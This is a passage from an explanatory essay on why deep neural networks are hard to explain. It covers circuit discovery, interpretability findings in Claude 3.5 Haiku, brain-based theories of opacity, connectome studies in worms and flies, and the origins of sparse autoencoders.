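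It also applies only to the *smallest* circuit. Finding a circuit from which no single part can be removed is much easier. The analyst can delete parts one at a time, put back any whose removal changes the output, and stop when no other part can be removed. With $n$ parts, this takes at most about $n^2$ runs of the network for each input. But the resulting circuit may be larger than necessary. Suppose a manager needs staff who can cover four languages. Ana speaks Polish and Urdu, Ben speaks Arabic and Somali, Carla speaks Polish and Arabic, Dan speaks only Urdu, and Eva speaks only Somali. Ana and Ben would be enough, but a manager who starts with all five and dismisses Ana and then Ben still needs all three of the others.

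Researchers who report a circuit in a large model have almost always found it with a shortcut like this one, and they usually can't know whether a much smaller or quite different circuit would have worked as well. Guarantees about what the search has found would help, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery that provides them. These guarantees would cover the circuit's behaviour, but people would still have to work out what its parts mean.

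### How far the methods reach

Researchers can reliably tell whether a layer carries information about a property they specify, provided they test the probe on new data and compare it with a simple baseline. They can also show that changing particular activations changes a particular output. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active in a task with no obvious arithmetic, when Claude 3.5 Haiku was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and the model correctly gave 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the year changed to 1998. This shows that the feature affects the last digit, even if its exact label remains in doubt.

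Researchers can recover only some of the steps behind a single answer. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. Inside the model, they found features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not mentioned. When they suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. Such an explanation could be useful to a doctor, but it covers only some of the active features. For another patient, with chest symptoms, the graph did not show whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against another. In about half the poems they examined, the researchers found features for a planned rhyme before the start of the line. They can't tell whether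 the model did not plan in the other poems or whether it did and their features failed to show it.

No one can yet explain a large language model in a way that holds for all its inputs. The replacement model has connections between features that don't depend on the prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of them hard to understand, partly because many link features that are never active together. The features themselves are often narrower than their labels suggest. The researchers collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no single feature that was active in all of them.

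This gap matters most to people who need to know that a model does *not* do something. An engineer can show that a tumour classifier responds to a scanner's mark by finding one mechanism, but to rule out any such mechanism she would have to account for all the mechanisms in the model. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no sign of danger with their methods would be only modest evidence that a model was safe, because they could easily have missed the part that mattered.

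## What are the competing explanations for why deep networks are hard to explain?

Size, nonlinearity and superposition explain much of the opacity of deep networks without reference to brains. But because human brains already solve problems such as recognising a face, some cognitive scientists and philosophers look for the source of the opacity in how deep networks relate to brains.

Pavone and Plebe (2021), in *How Neurons in Deep Models Relate with Neurons in the Brain*, presented two possible justifications for the problem of explainable AI. One is that our knowledge of how the brain solves a problem may be incomplete, so that we cannot turn its solution into an algorithm. The other is that the brain's solution may not be the most effective one for digital computers. Perconti and Plebe (2021), in *Brain Inspiration Is Not Panacea*, had first suggested both to explain why deep learning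 does so well with learning rules and image processing unlike the brain's.

But a method can differ from the brain's and still be easy to follow, as long division is. Both suggestions need extra premises to explain why deep networks are hard to understand as well as why they succeed.

### The knowledge-gap explanation

1. Brains solve many of the problems that deep networks solve, such as recognising objects.
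2. Nobody knows in enough detail how brains do this.
3. Engineers therefore cannot write the brain's method as an algorithm, and leave it to training to find some other method.
4. People could understand a network that used the brain's method.
5. So deep networks are hard to explain because our knowledge of the brain is incomplete.

The argument compares today's networks with one that nobody has built. If neuroscientists could state how a radiologist's brain picks out a tumour, engineers could program that procedure into the scan classifier. They would then know what the classifier was doing because they had programmed the procedure themselves.

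People have also made a simpler argument from our ignorance of the brain. According to Pavone and Plebe, comparing the ancestors of today's networks to the brain made them more acceptable, since nobody fully understands brains either. On this view, networks work roughly as brains do and are mysterious for the same reasons, which contradicts step 3. Pavone and Plebe reject this argument because brains and deep networks adjust their connections in very different ways.

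### The efficiency explanation

1. Engineers mostly choose the methods that perform best on digital computers.
2. For many problems, these are not the brain's methods.
3. People could understand a network that used the brain's method.
4. Methods unlike the brain's are harder for people to understand.
5. So the networks in use are hard to explain because the best methods for machines are not the brain's.

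Step 2 is physically plausible. Metals and semiconductors do not work inside living organisms, so their electrical parts had to evolve around ions such as sodium and potassium. A method that suits such parts may not make full use of a computer's speed and precision. Pavone and Plebe also report that the advantages of deep learning have disappeared whenever researchers copied biological learning in more detail.

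Step 4 is much weaker. Pavone and Plebe say that the brain's learning differs drastically from backpropagation, but students implement backpropagation in a first course. Restricting the step to the methods that training finds inside large networks would not strengthen it. Those methods are hard to follow because so many parts interact, and a method that the brain shared would be just as hard to follow if it had as many.

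### The premise that both explanations need

Both arguments assume that people could understand a network that used the brain's method. If they could not, a complete theory of the brain might only let engineers build another network that nobody could understand. Switching to the brain's method could then reduce performance without making networks easier to explain.

People can use a method without understanding it. They recognise a face instantly, for example, but cannot say how they do it. So the fact that our brains already use the method is a weak reason to accept the premise. A better reason is that anyone who copied the brain's method would first need a description of it, though whether that description would help depends on its length. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) discusses the idea that understanding is a kind of compression, with the example of Johannes Kepler, who reduced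 two decades of astronomical observations to three laws. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) applies a similar standard to neural networks by requiring an algorithm to be much shorter than the program it describes.

Nobody knows whether the brain meets this standard. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) rank systems by how compactly people could describe them. They think the brain might be easier to describe than a network that plays the board game Go, or so much harder that no compact description exists under any realistic assumption. If no such description exists, the shared premise is false. Pavone and Plebe call the brain "inherently opaque", which is hard to reconcile with both explanations they report.

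Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for a short description in the rules that produce a trained network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and they conjecture that the brain's rules for development and learning are also far easier to understand than what those rules produce. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes a related proposal to characterise a network by its architecture, objective and learning algorithm, but notes that this omits the dataset. A description of how a network sees might have to include all of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs.

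To explain a network, a description has to be short, but it also has to answer the question someone is asking. A description of how the network was trained can be short and still fail to do this, even when the training used no dataset. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go without any human games, by having it start from random moves and play against itself. The rules of Go, the training code and a record of the random choices would therefore determine its final weights, and would take up far less space than a list of all its games. Yet a player would learn almost nothing from them about the point of a particular move.

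### Can both explanations be true?

Perconti and Plebe say that their two suggestions are not necessarily mutually exclusive, and this is also true of the suggestions as explanations of opacity. If the shared premise holds, using the brain's method would make networks in everyday use understandable, provided that scientists knew the method and it performed well enough for engineers to adopt it. The first condition fails under the knowledge-gap explanation, and the second fails under the efficiency explanation. If both fail, a breakthrough in neuroscience would let engineers build an understandable network, but they would still have little reason to use it.

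The explanation may also differ from one problem to another. Scientists might know the brain's method for one task but find it slow on a computer. For another task, the brain's method might be excellent but still unknown. The explanations cannot each be the whole reason that the same network is opaque. And if networks are mysterious because they work as brains do, the efficiency explanation must be wrong, since it requires them to work differently.

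### Fazi's incommensurability thesis

Both explanations assume that people could in principle write down the brain's method and compare it with a machine's. Fazi (2020), in *Beyond Human*, doubts that human and machine abstractions have enough in common for such a comparison. Her example is a program that learns to recognise a handwritten zero from thousands of scans. A person might notice that a zero looks like a vertical oval, but the program detects complex patterns of darker and lighter pixels, expressed as matrices of numbers, and forms representations that she thinks no human would or could have formed.

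Fazi calls human and machine abstraction *incommensurable*, meaning that they have no common standard of measurement. She argues that conveying an abstraction requires some shared experience, and that people share none with a computing machine. She concludes that researchers who look inside a deep network may find nothing to translate, because a human representation of its contents was never possible.

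Her thesis is about the different grounds on which people and machines form abstractions, and she says it is not strictly a claim about cognitive science. Pavone and Plebe bring it closer to biology and offer it as a third justification for the explainability problem. They argue that the constraints of living tissue forced evolution along winding paths, so its solutions are not comparable with those of engineers, and are neither better nor worse. They support this with differences in physical structure, learning and abstraction. For example, some neurons have about 500 inputs or fewer and others have well over 200,000.

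Physical differences are weak evidence here. An abacus and a pocket calculator have no parts in common, but both can add 36 and 59, and a person can understand how each does it. Pavone and Plebe also accept a broad definition of computation that covers both brains and computers. Their claim that neither kind of solution is better is hard to reconcile with the efficiency explanation, which ranks the two by how well they work in a machine. They themselves rank learning methods when they compare results on large benchmarks. Brains and networks can therefore be compared by their results, so the thesis has to be about representations.

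### Does a different representation rule out translation?

A tiny version of the handwritten zero shows that it does not. Take images of three pixels by three, where a dark pixel counts as 1 and a light one as 0. A program multiplies each pixel by the number in the same position in this matrix, adds up the products, and reports a zero if the total is 8:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&-8&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

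The total is 8 only when all eight outer pixels are dark and the centre is light. The program contains no concept of an oval, and its representation is entirely numerical, but "a dark ring around a light centre" translates that representation exactly.

A real network has far more numbers. Anyone can still write out the arithmetic, but there may be no short phrase that describes what it does. Even nine black-or-white pixels can form $2^9 = 512$ images, and there are $2^{512}$ different rules for dividing those images into zeros and everything else. Fewer than $2^{101}$ descriptions fit into 100 bits, so almost none of these rules has a description that short. A network that followed a randomly chosen rule would almost certainly have no short description.

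But training favours rules that work on real handwriting, rather than choosing them at random, and real zeros have a lot in common. The evidence so far is mixed on whether the rules it finds have short descriptions. A few sentences are enough to describe the main paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, but on some other prompts much of the computation ended up in error nodes.

The mathematical origin of the word "incommensurable" supports a modest reading of the thesis, because two things can lack a common measure and still be compared as precisely as anyone needs. Greek mathematicians called two lengths incommensurable if no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. The side and the diagonal of a square are an example. If the ratio of the diagonal to the side were $p/q$ in whole numbers, then $p^2 = 2q^2$. But the factor 2 occurs an even number of times in $p^2$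 and an odd number of times in $2q^2$, so no such whole numbers exist. Still, the diagonal is longer than the side, and fractions can approximate the ratio closely. The fraction 7/5 is accurate to within about 1 per cent, and 99/70 to within 0.01 per cent.

Fazi accepts part of this. She notes that the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who applied the term to rival scientific theories in 1962, thought incommensurable theories could still be compared. She also follows Kuhn in separating translation from interpretation. People can learn what a foreign word means even when their own language has no equivalent, as English speakers did with *Schadenfreude*. They might learn a network's concepts in the same way. Her thesis is therefore more useful as a warning that some features may have no ready-made human label than as a proof that explanation must fail.

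Her requirement of common experience seems too strong. Pavone and Plebe compare networks to bats, whose perception we cannot imagine even though we understand the physics of it. But the physics is an explanation, because it shows how an echo gives the distance to an object. If the echo returns after a hundredth of a second, the sound has travelled about 3.4 metres, so the object is about 1.7 metres away. An engineer who wants to fix a network needs that kind of explanation and does not need to know what it would be like to be the network.

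Pavone and Plebe give another example, taken from the materials scientist Elizabeth Holm, that counts both for and against the thesis. A network for diagnosing eye disease exploited differences between male and female retinas that no one had noticed before. Fazi would expect a network to pick up something outside human knowledge, but researchers could recognise what this one had found, and the finding prompted them to investigate how and why the retinas differ.

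The philosopher Donald Davidson objected to the idea of conceptual schemes that nobody could translate. Roughly, he argued that whatever lets us recognise something as a way of thinking also gives us a start on translating it. Shane Denson raised this critique in a commentary on Fazi's work on language models. In her reply, *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi maintains that these models construct "a representational world within" instead of referring to *the* world. Even if she is right, people may still be able to describe the world inside the model.

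### Faries and Raja's theory desert

Faries and Raja (2022), in *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts*, blame the difficulty of explaining deep networks that serve as models of the brain on the theories cognitive scientists bring to them. Someone who uses a network to predict forest fires may care only about accuracy, but a cognitive scientist also has to explain how the network reaches its results. *How Can Deep Neural Networks Inform Theory in Psychological Science?* similarly notes that it is unclear what such inscrutable networks mean for theories of human thought.

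The dominant theory in cognitive science treats thinking as computation over representations, so researchers ask which group of units carries out each step and what each group represents. Faries and Raja argue that these questions seem to have no answer in a network with millions of interacting parameters. Scientists then either use the network without any theory or keep applying one that cannot make it transparent. They call this situation a "theory desert" and deny that networks are black boxes by nature.

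They also find attempts to match the layers of an image network to stages of the brain's visual system unconvincing. They argue that only the network's good performance supports the match, and that researchers have to decide for themselves which part of the brain each part of the network stands for. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, criticise this kind of inference more broadly. Two programs can give the same answers by different methods, so human-like performance alone does not show that a network works like a brain.

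Faries and Raja want to replace the dominant theory with ecological psychology, which J. J. Gibson and E. J. Gibson founded in the 1960s. On this approach, animals perceive by detecting patterns in light or sound that stay the same while other things vary. One such pattern, called tau, tells an observer how soon an approaching object will arrive:

$$\tau = \frac{\theta}{d\theta/dt}$$

$\theta$ is the angle the object takes up in the visual field, and the denominator is the speed at which this angle grows. A ball that is 0.2 metres wide and 10 metres away takes up about 0.02 radians. If it approaches at 5 metres per second, the angle grows by 0.01 radians per second, so tau is 2 seconds, which is the time until the ball arrives. Tau doesn't depend on the ball's colour, or on its width, since doubling the width doubles both the angle and its growth rate.

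Faries and Raja argue that if brains judge arrival times by detecting tau, a network that models the brain must also be detecting tau. They say researchers should train the network on data that contains tau, and can then ignore the many other ways the images vary.

That "must" depends on accepting the theory, and a real network might find a shortcut. Suppose every ball in the training data is 0.2 metres wide and moves at 5 metres per second. The network could then calculate the arrival time as $0.04/\theta$ without using how fast the angle grows. It would be right about every training example, but for a ball twice as wide, 10 metres away and moving at the same speed, it would give 1 second instead of 2. Varying the size and speed of the balls would remove this shortcut, so the proposal is good advice about data, but researchers would still have to test the network to find out what it had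 learned.

Faries and Raja admit that part of a network's opacity comes from its size, that their remedy would leave open *how* a network detects tau, and that it applies only to networks that serve as models of the brain. In Creel's terms, they offer some functional transparency without structural transparency. The remedy also depends on knowing the relevant variable in advance, and nobody has an equivalent of tau for diagnosing a tumour or completing a sentence.

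Their diagnosis resembles the knowledge-gap explanation, since both attribute opacity to something scientists do not know. But it would call for different research, because more brain recordings would not help much if scientists kept interpreting them with the same theory.

### What each position predicts

These positions imply different things about neuroscience and about brain-like models such as Spaun, a simulation whose layout broadly matches parts of the brain. But such models' performance will be hard to interpret as evidence. *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?* (2026) points out that even a simple model takes long hours of debugging and tuning, so it is often very hard to tell whether a brain-inspired idea worked because of the inspiration or because of an implementation detail.

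Ease of explanation is a better test. Under both the knowledge-gap and efficiency explanations, we should expect faithful copies of the brain's methods to be easier to explain, because both rely on the shared premise. The table gives the most natural reading of each position and includes, for comparison, the view that only size and interaction matter.

| Position | Progress in neuroscience | Performance of brain-like models | Ease of explaining brain-like models |
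|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | Makes it possible to build understandable networks | Improves as the copies become more accurate | Easier, once scientists know the method being copied |
| Efficiency | Does little for the networks in everyday use | Stays behind on digital computers, even with accurate copies | Easier, but at a cost in performance |
| Incommensurability | Does not close the gap between people and machines | No clear prediction | No easier, because the model is still a machine |
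| Theory desert | Helps only if it comes with a better theory of perception | No clear prediction | Easier if a theory identifies what the model has to detect |
| Size and interaction only | Helps only if it leads to shorter descriptions | No clear prediction | No easier than other networks of similar size and complexity |

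## Would a better understanding of the brain make networks easier to explain?

If the knowledge-gap explanation is right, neuroscientists could make networks easier to explain by finding out how brains recognise a face or read a scan. Engineers could then copy a method that people understand. Nobody knows enough about the human brain to try this. But scientists have complete or nearly complete wiring diagrams for a few much smaller systems, and these give some idea of how useful better data would be.

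A better understanding of the brain may not make networks easier to explain. Even with perfect data on a brain, neuroscientists would be roughly where AI researchers already are with their networks, which they can inspect completely but still struggle to explain.

### A chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine that people already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect, and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip and treated them as its behaviours.

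Engineers agree on what a good explanation of this chip looks like, and electrical engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers. The circuit that adds consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead to anything like this explanation.

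One such method is to damage a part of the brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Researchers tried this on a microprocessor running three video games, disabling its transistors one at a time and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Another 186 transistors were each necessary for only one game. The transistors do simple jobs such as addition, and a game fails if it needs the job that the missing transistor did. A careless researcher could wrongly conclude from these results that some transistors are specific to one game, such as Donkey Kong.

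A small adder shows how this can happen. Suppose one game adds 1 and 1 as it starts up, which in binary is 01 + 01 = 10. Another game adds 2 and 1, which is 10 + 01 = 11. Only the first sum carries a digit into the next column. If someone breaks the carry circuit, the first game gets 00 and crashes, while the second runs normally. The circuit carries digits, so calling it "the circuit for the first game" would badly misdescribe it, even though only the first game needs it.

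The other methods produced patterns that would look familiar to a neuroscientist. Some transistors switched at rates that depended on the brightness of the latest pixel, much as some neurons respond to brightness, but none of the paper's five examples directly helped set that brightness. The average activity of whole regions had brain-like rhythms, but these were only by-products of the computation. An algorithm that sorts parts by their connections found several types of transistor, although the chip has only one physical type.

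Some of the findings were correct. A statistical test of which regions influence which others identified several connections correctly, although it missed an obvious one. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But knowing about the clock and that signal doesn't explain how the chip adds.

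Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from a chip to a brain. They also simulated only the first seconds of each game and used mostly textbook methods. They think researchers could have learned much more by controlling exactly which instructions the chip ran, or by looking for an adder, knowing in advance that chips contain them. The chip has a short description because a small team designed it from parts with separate functions, but these methods failed to find it. Nobody knows whether the brain has a comparable description that better methods could find.

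The experiment is also a warning for people who study neural networks, because they too remove neurons and label them by what makes them active. If removing a neuron stops an image classifier from recognising cats, the neuron may be no more specific to cats than the carry circuit is to the first game.

Jonas and Kording also suggest that our difficulty in understanding deep learning may be a sign that the brain is hard to understand too, if it learns by anything like gradient descent. In that case, both would be hard to explain for the same reason, and ignorance of the brain would not be what makes networks hard to explain, contrary to the knowledge-gap explanation.

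### The worm's wiring diagram

A real nervous system might suit these methods better than a chip does. The obvious one to try belongs to *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long whose hermaphrodites have exactly 302 neurons. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes how Sydney Brenner's group in Cambridge mapped its connections, producing what is now called a connectome. They cut worms into very thin slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Their computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory, so they traced each neuron through the prints by hand with coloured pens. The project took 15 years. The map, published in 1986, includes about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 electrical junctions and 2,000 connections to muscles.

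For some behaviours, the map quickly led to an explanation. One set of motor neurons drives the worm forward, another drives it backward, and a group of "command" neurons controls which set operates. Touch receptors in the tail connect to the forward circuit, and those in the head connect to the backward circuit, so the worm moves away from a touch at either end. Researchers confirmed the role of the receptors by killing them with a laser, after which the worm no longer reacted to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair. People want the same sort of explanation for a neural network, with a few identified parts, a role for each, and a prediction that an experiment can test.

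Other behaviours turned out to be much harder to explain. After nearly four decades of work with the map, the circuits behind the worm's behaviour are still incompletely described and the functions of many of its neurons are unknown, according to Emmons's *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (2024).

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how well the wiring predicts what the neurons do. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and recorded the other neurons' responses. The data covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. They then simulated the same experiment in a model that took its connections from the wiring diagram.

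The model got some things right, since the pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. But the overall agreement was poor. A common measure of agreement is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the measured response of one pair, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for it, and $\bar{y}$ is the average measured response. Perfect predictions score 1. Someone who ignored the wiring and guessed the average for every pair would score 0. Even after rescaling to give the best fit, the model scored below 0.

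One problem is that a wiring diagram doesn't show how strong a connection is, and often doesn't show whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, so the model had to rely on estimates. When Randi and colleagues instead chose the strengths and signs that best fitted their own measurements, the agreement improved but was still poor.

Another problem is that some signals do not travel along the wiring. Neurons can also release chemical messengers that drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the model predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it, but all three responded strongly. In mutant worms that have trouble releasing these messengers, the responses were weak or absent.

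The worms in these experiments were immobilised, and the genetic changes that made the recordings possible had left them less active than normal. The simulation also depends on assumptions about how fast neurons react. But some of the mismatch doesn't depend on the simulation, because many directly connected pairs of neurons showed no reliable response when tested.

Later models have done better on parts of the worm. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models a core group of neurons that control movement and finds that the group is biased towards moving forward. The measured responses also predicted the worm's neural activity without stimulation better than the wiring did. This progress is useful, but a table of 23,433 responses, like a list of a network's weights, explains little.

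### What a fly's wiring made predictable

Fruit flies provide a more encouraging case. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the circuits that flies use to see motion. The model has 45,669 simulated neurons of 64 types, connected only where the fly's wiring diagram shows a connection. The diagram doesn't show how quickly each type of neuron reacts or how strong a single synapse is, so the researchers set 734 such parameters by gradient descent, training the model to judge movement in film clips. They trained 50 versions, which ended up with different parameter values.

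The researchers had not used any recordings from flies to build the model, so they could test it against existing ones. Some neurons in the fly's visual system respond when a spot gets brighter, and others respond when it gets darker. Experimenters already knew which change 32 of the cell types respond to, and the median prediction across the versions of the model was right for all 32. The model also correctly identified T4 and T5 as the cells that respond to movement in a particular direction. It made some mistakes, such as predicting the wrong response for a cell type called Tm4.

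The wiring and the training were both necessary. When the researchers kept the wiring but set the 734 numbers at random, the model still got brightness right but did badly on direction. When they trained a model using only which *types* of cell connect to each other, its predictions were poor.

The model also shows how a T4 cell can detect direction. The cell receives fast excitation from one point in the fly's view and delayed inhibition from a neighbouring point. Suppose a bright edge takes 50 milliseconds to move between the two points, and the inhibition is delayed by 50 milliseconds. If the edge crosses the exciting point first, the excitation arrives at once and the inhibition arrives 100 milliseconds later, so the cell has time to respond. If the edge crosses the inhibiting point first, the inhibition arrives 50 milliseconds later, just as the edge reaches the exciting point, and cancels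 the excitation.

Anyone can follow this short description of how a brain solves a problem. It supports the premise that people could understand a network that used the brain's method, at least for this task. But experimenters had worked out much of the mechanism by studying flies, and the model's results mainly matched theirs. The task is also very simple compared with diagnosing a tumour.

Even here, the wiring and the task did not determine the mechanism. For the cell type T4c, the 50 trained versions fell into three groups. In one group the cell preferred upward movement, as it does in real flies. In another it preferred downward movement, and in the third it had no preference. The groups had average errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 on the training task, so the correct group performed only slightly better. A recording of T4c in a living fly is enough to identify the correct group, which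 also gives the right behaviour for two of the cell types that feed into T4c. Méloux and colleagues had a similar problem when they found many mechanisms in one small artificial network.

A further experiment by Lappalainen and colleagues suggests that wiring is most informative when connections are sparse. They built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then trained new networks with the same connections but unknown strengths. When only 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, the activity of the original and new neurons had a median correlation of 0.85. With 80 per cent, it was 0.38. Brains are sparsely connected, so their wiring is a better guide to what their neurons do than it would be in most artificial networks, which are densely connected. However, engineers already know the connection strengths in artificial networks.

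Other researchers have used the fly's wiring to suggest what particular cells do. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024), Seung predicts that six cell types belong to a circuit for seeing shapes. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) finds that activity in the fly's brain may be best described in terms of small groups of neurons, where each group has little effect on the others. If that is right, it should be easier to explain a brain part by part, but researchers will have to stimulate real neurons to find out.

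A mouse's brain is far larger, and researchers have so far mapped only parts of it in detail. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, along with recordings of some 75,000 neurons in the same tissue, made while the mouse watched films. By combining the two, researchers found that neurons with similar visual preferences are more likely to connect with each other. This is a general rule of wiring, which falls far short of explaining how a mouse recognises anything.

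### Prediction and understanding in neuroscience

The fly model is itself a neural network that researchers had to train and then analyse. Such models are increasingly common in neuroscience, and some philosophers worry that scientists are replacing one black box with another. Crook and Kästner's *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* discusses an example from research on arm movements. In 1986 Georgopoulos and colleagues published a simple way to estimate the direction of a movement from activity in the motor cortex. Each neuron has a preferred direction, and the estimate is the sum of these directions, each weighted by how active the neuron is. In 2012 Sussillo and colleagues used a recurrent neural network for a similar task. It predicts movements well but is too complex to understand at a glance.

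The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta concludes from this comparison that neuroscientists face a trade-off between prediction and understanding. Crook and Kästner reply that neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and that a complicated model can help them do so if they put enough work into interpreting it. This is a good defence of using neural networks to study brains. It applies less well to a network that labels patients' scans, because there the network itself needs explaining.

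They also distinguish two reasons networks are hard to explain. Training produces a network without an explanation of how it works, so someone has to find one afterwards, and that explanation may be too complicated to follow. Copying a method that neuroscientists had already described would give engineers an explanation from the start, but it might not be a simple one.

### How transparent are people?

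People are often bad at explaining their own decisions. Still, many would feel more comfortable with a doctor's judgement than with a network's because they can ask the doctor for reasons. This may be one reason the idea that a brain-like network would be easy to understand appeals to people.

Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnea have all, by coincidence, had bushy eyebrows. A new patient, Eric, sleeps badly and has bushy eyebrows, and Mary diagnoses sleep apnea. Eric saw her looking at his eyebrows and suspects that they influenced the diagnosis. Mary may not know whether they did, and no one else can find out by inspecting her brain.

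Psychologists have found that people sometimes give reasons for choices they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, they handed people the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. But on three of the 15 trials, they used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People noticed the switch at the time in only about 13 per cent of these trials. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. In the remaining trials, people explained why they had chosen a face that they had turned down. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had picked wore none.

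The experiment shows that people can sincerely give a false reason for a choice, and that neither they nor their listeners can tell from how it sounds that it is false. Choosing between strangers' faces is a trivial decision, though, and doctors probably know more about why they made a diagnosis. *Artificial cognition* (Taylor and Taylor, 2020) quotes a similar point by Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google. He said that people make a decision first and come up with the explanation when someone asks, and that a network that learned to explain another network's answers might also come up with its explanations afterwards.

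Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than people, since an engineer could in principle print out every step of a network's computation. But his own argument about size implies that nobody could understand the printout. A stronger reason is that engineers can repeat a network's decision. If a network had diagnosed Eric from a photograph, an engineer could edit the eyebrows and run it again. Mary would remember Eric, so her second diagnosis would not be independent of her first.

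People still manage to explain themselves well enough for most purposes. Sarkar gives the example of a child who ate his brother's dessert because the brother had stolen a sausage from him. The explanation leaves out nearly everything that happened in the child's brain, but it satisfies his mother, who wants to know what made this evening different from one when each boy eats his own dessert. Sarkar argues that brain-sized networks will similarly have to work out what people are really asking, and that even then some of their outputs may have no satisfactory explanation.

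In the thesis *Epistemic opacity* (2025), Schoeman goes further and argues that opacity may be a feature of such networks rather than a fault. Artificial neural networks began as models of the brain, and people now struggle to understand them much as they struggle to understand brains. If opacity emerges in complex systems of this kind, we should not be surprised to find it in both.

This seems a good reason not to be surprised that networks are opaque. But the toy network that scores scan patches also has brain-like units and connections, and it isn't opaque, so Schoeman's argument must depend mostly on complexity. Opacity can also be a problem even if we expect it. Hospitals have long experience of doctors' mistakes and deal with them through second opinions and complaints procedures. They have much less experience of networks' mistakes, and a network may fail in ways that no doctor would.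 Schoeman's view also raises a problem for the knowledge-gap explanation, because it implies that a network could copy the brain closely and be just as hard to understand.

### Borrowing ideas and methods

The best argument for neuroscience and psychology is that they have already helped researchers explain networks, in ways that did not require knowing how the brain solves a problem.

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for features in a network's activations, descend from an idea about vision. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked why many cells in the visual cortex respond to short edges at particular angles. They suspected that these cells allow the brain to describe any natural scene with only a few active cells at a time. To test the idea, they had a computer search for a set of patterns $\phi_i$ that could rebuild small patches of photographs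 while using few patterns for each patch. It minimised

$$\Big\lVert I - \sum_i a_i \phi_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i)$$

where $I$ is the patch, $a_i$ is the amount of pattern $i$ in it, and $S$ is a penalty that keeps most of the amounts near zero. The patterns that emerged were short edges at various angles, much like the ones to which the cells respond. Nobody had told the program to look for edges.

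One of the penalties they considered was the absolute value of $a_i$. With that penalty, the formula is the loss of a sparse autoencoder, except that it measures the error in reconstructing patches of photographs instead of a network's activations. So researchers turned a hypothesis about how brains represent images into a tool for analyzing artificial networks.

An idea about the brain made networks easier to study, but this does little to support the knowledge-gap explanation, because the tool would work equally well if the visual cortex turned out to do something else. It depends on the artificial network having features that are rarely active, which researchers have to check separately. Korznikov and colleagues' doubts about sparse autoencoders are also about artificial networks, so no discovery about the visual cortex would resolve them.

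Psychology has contributed a way of designing experiments. Taylor and Taylor point out that psychologists have spent about 150 years studying a black box they couldn't open. In the 1860s Franciscus Donders timed people's responses to tasks with different numbers of mental steps, and subtracted one time from another to estimate how long the extra step took. Timing responses doesn't help with an ordinary image classifier, which does the same amount of arithmetic for every picture, but researchers can still use the general approach of stating a hypothesis about what causes the behaviour, choosing inputs that could prove it wrong, and changing one thing at a time. Taylor and Taylor think that explainable AI researchers have neglected this approach and relied too much on explanations constructed after the fact.

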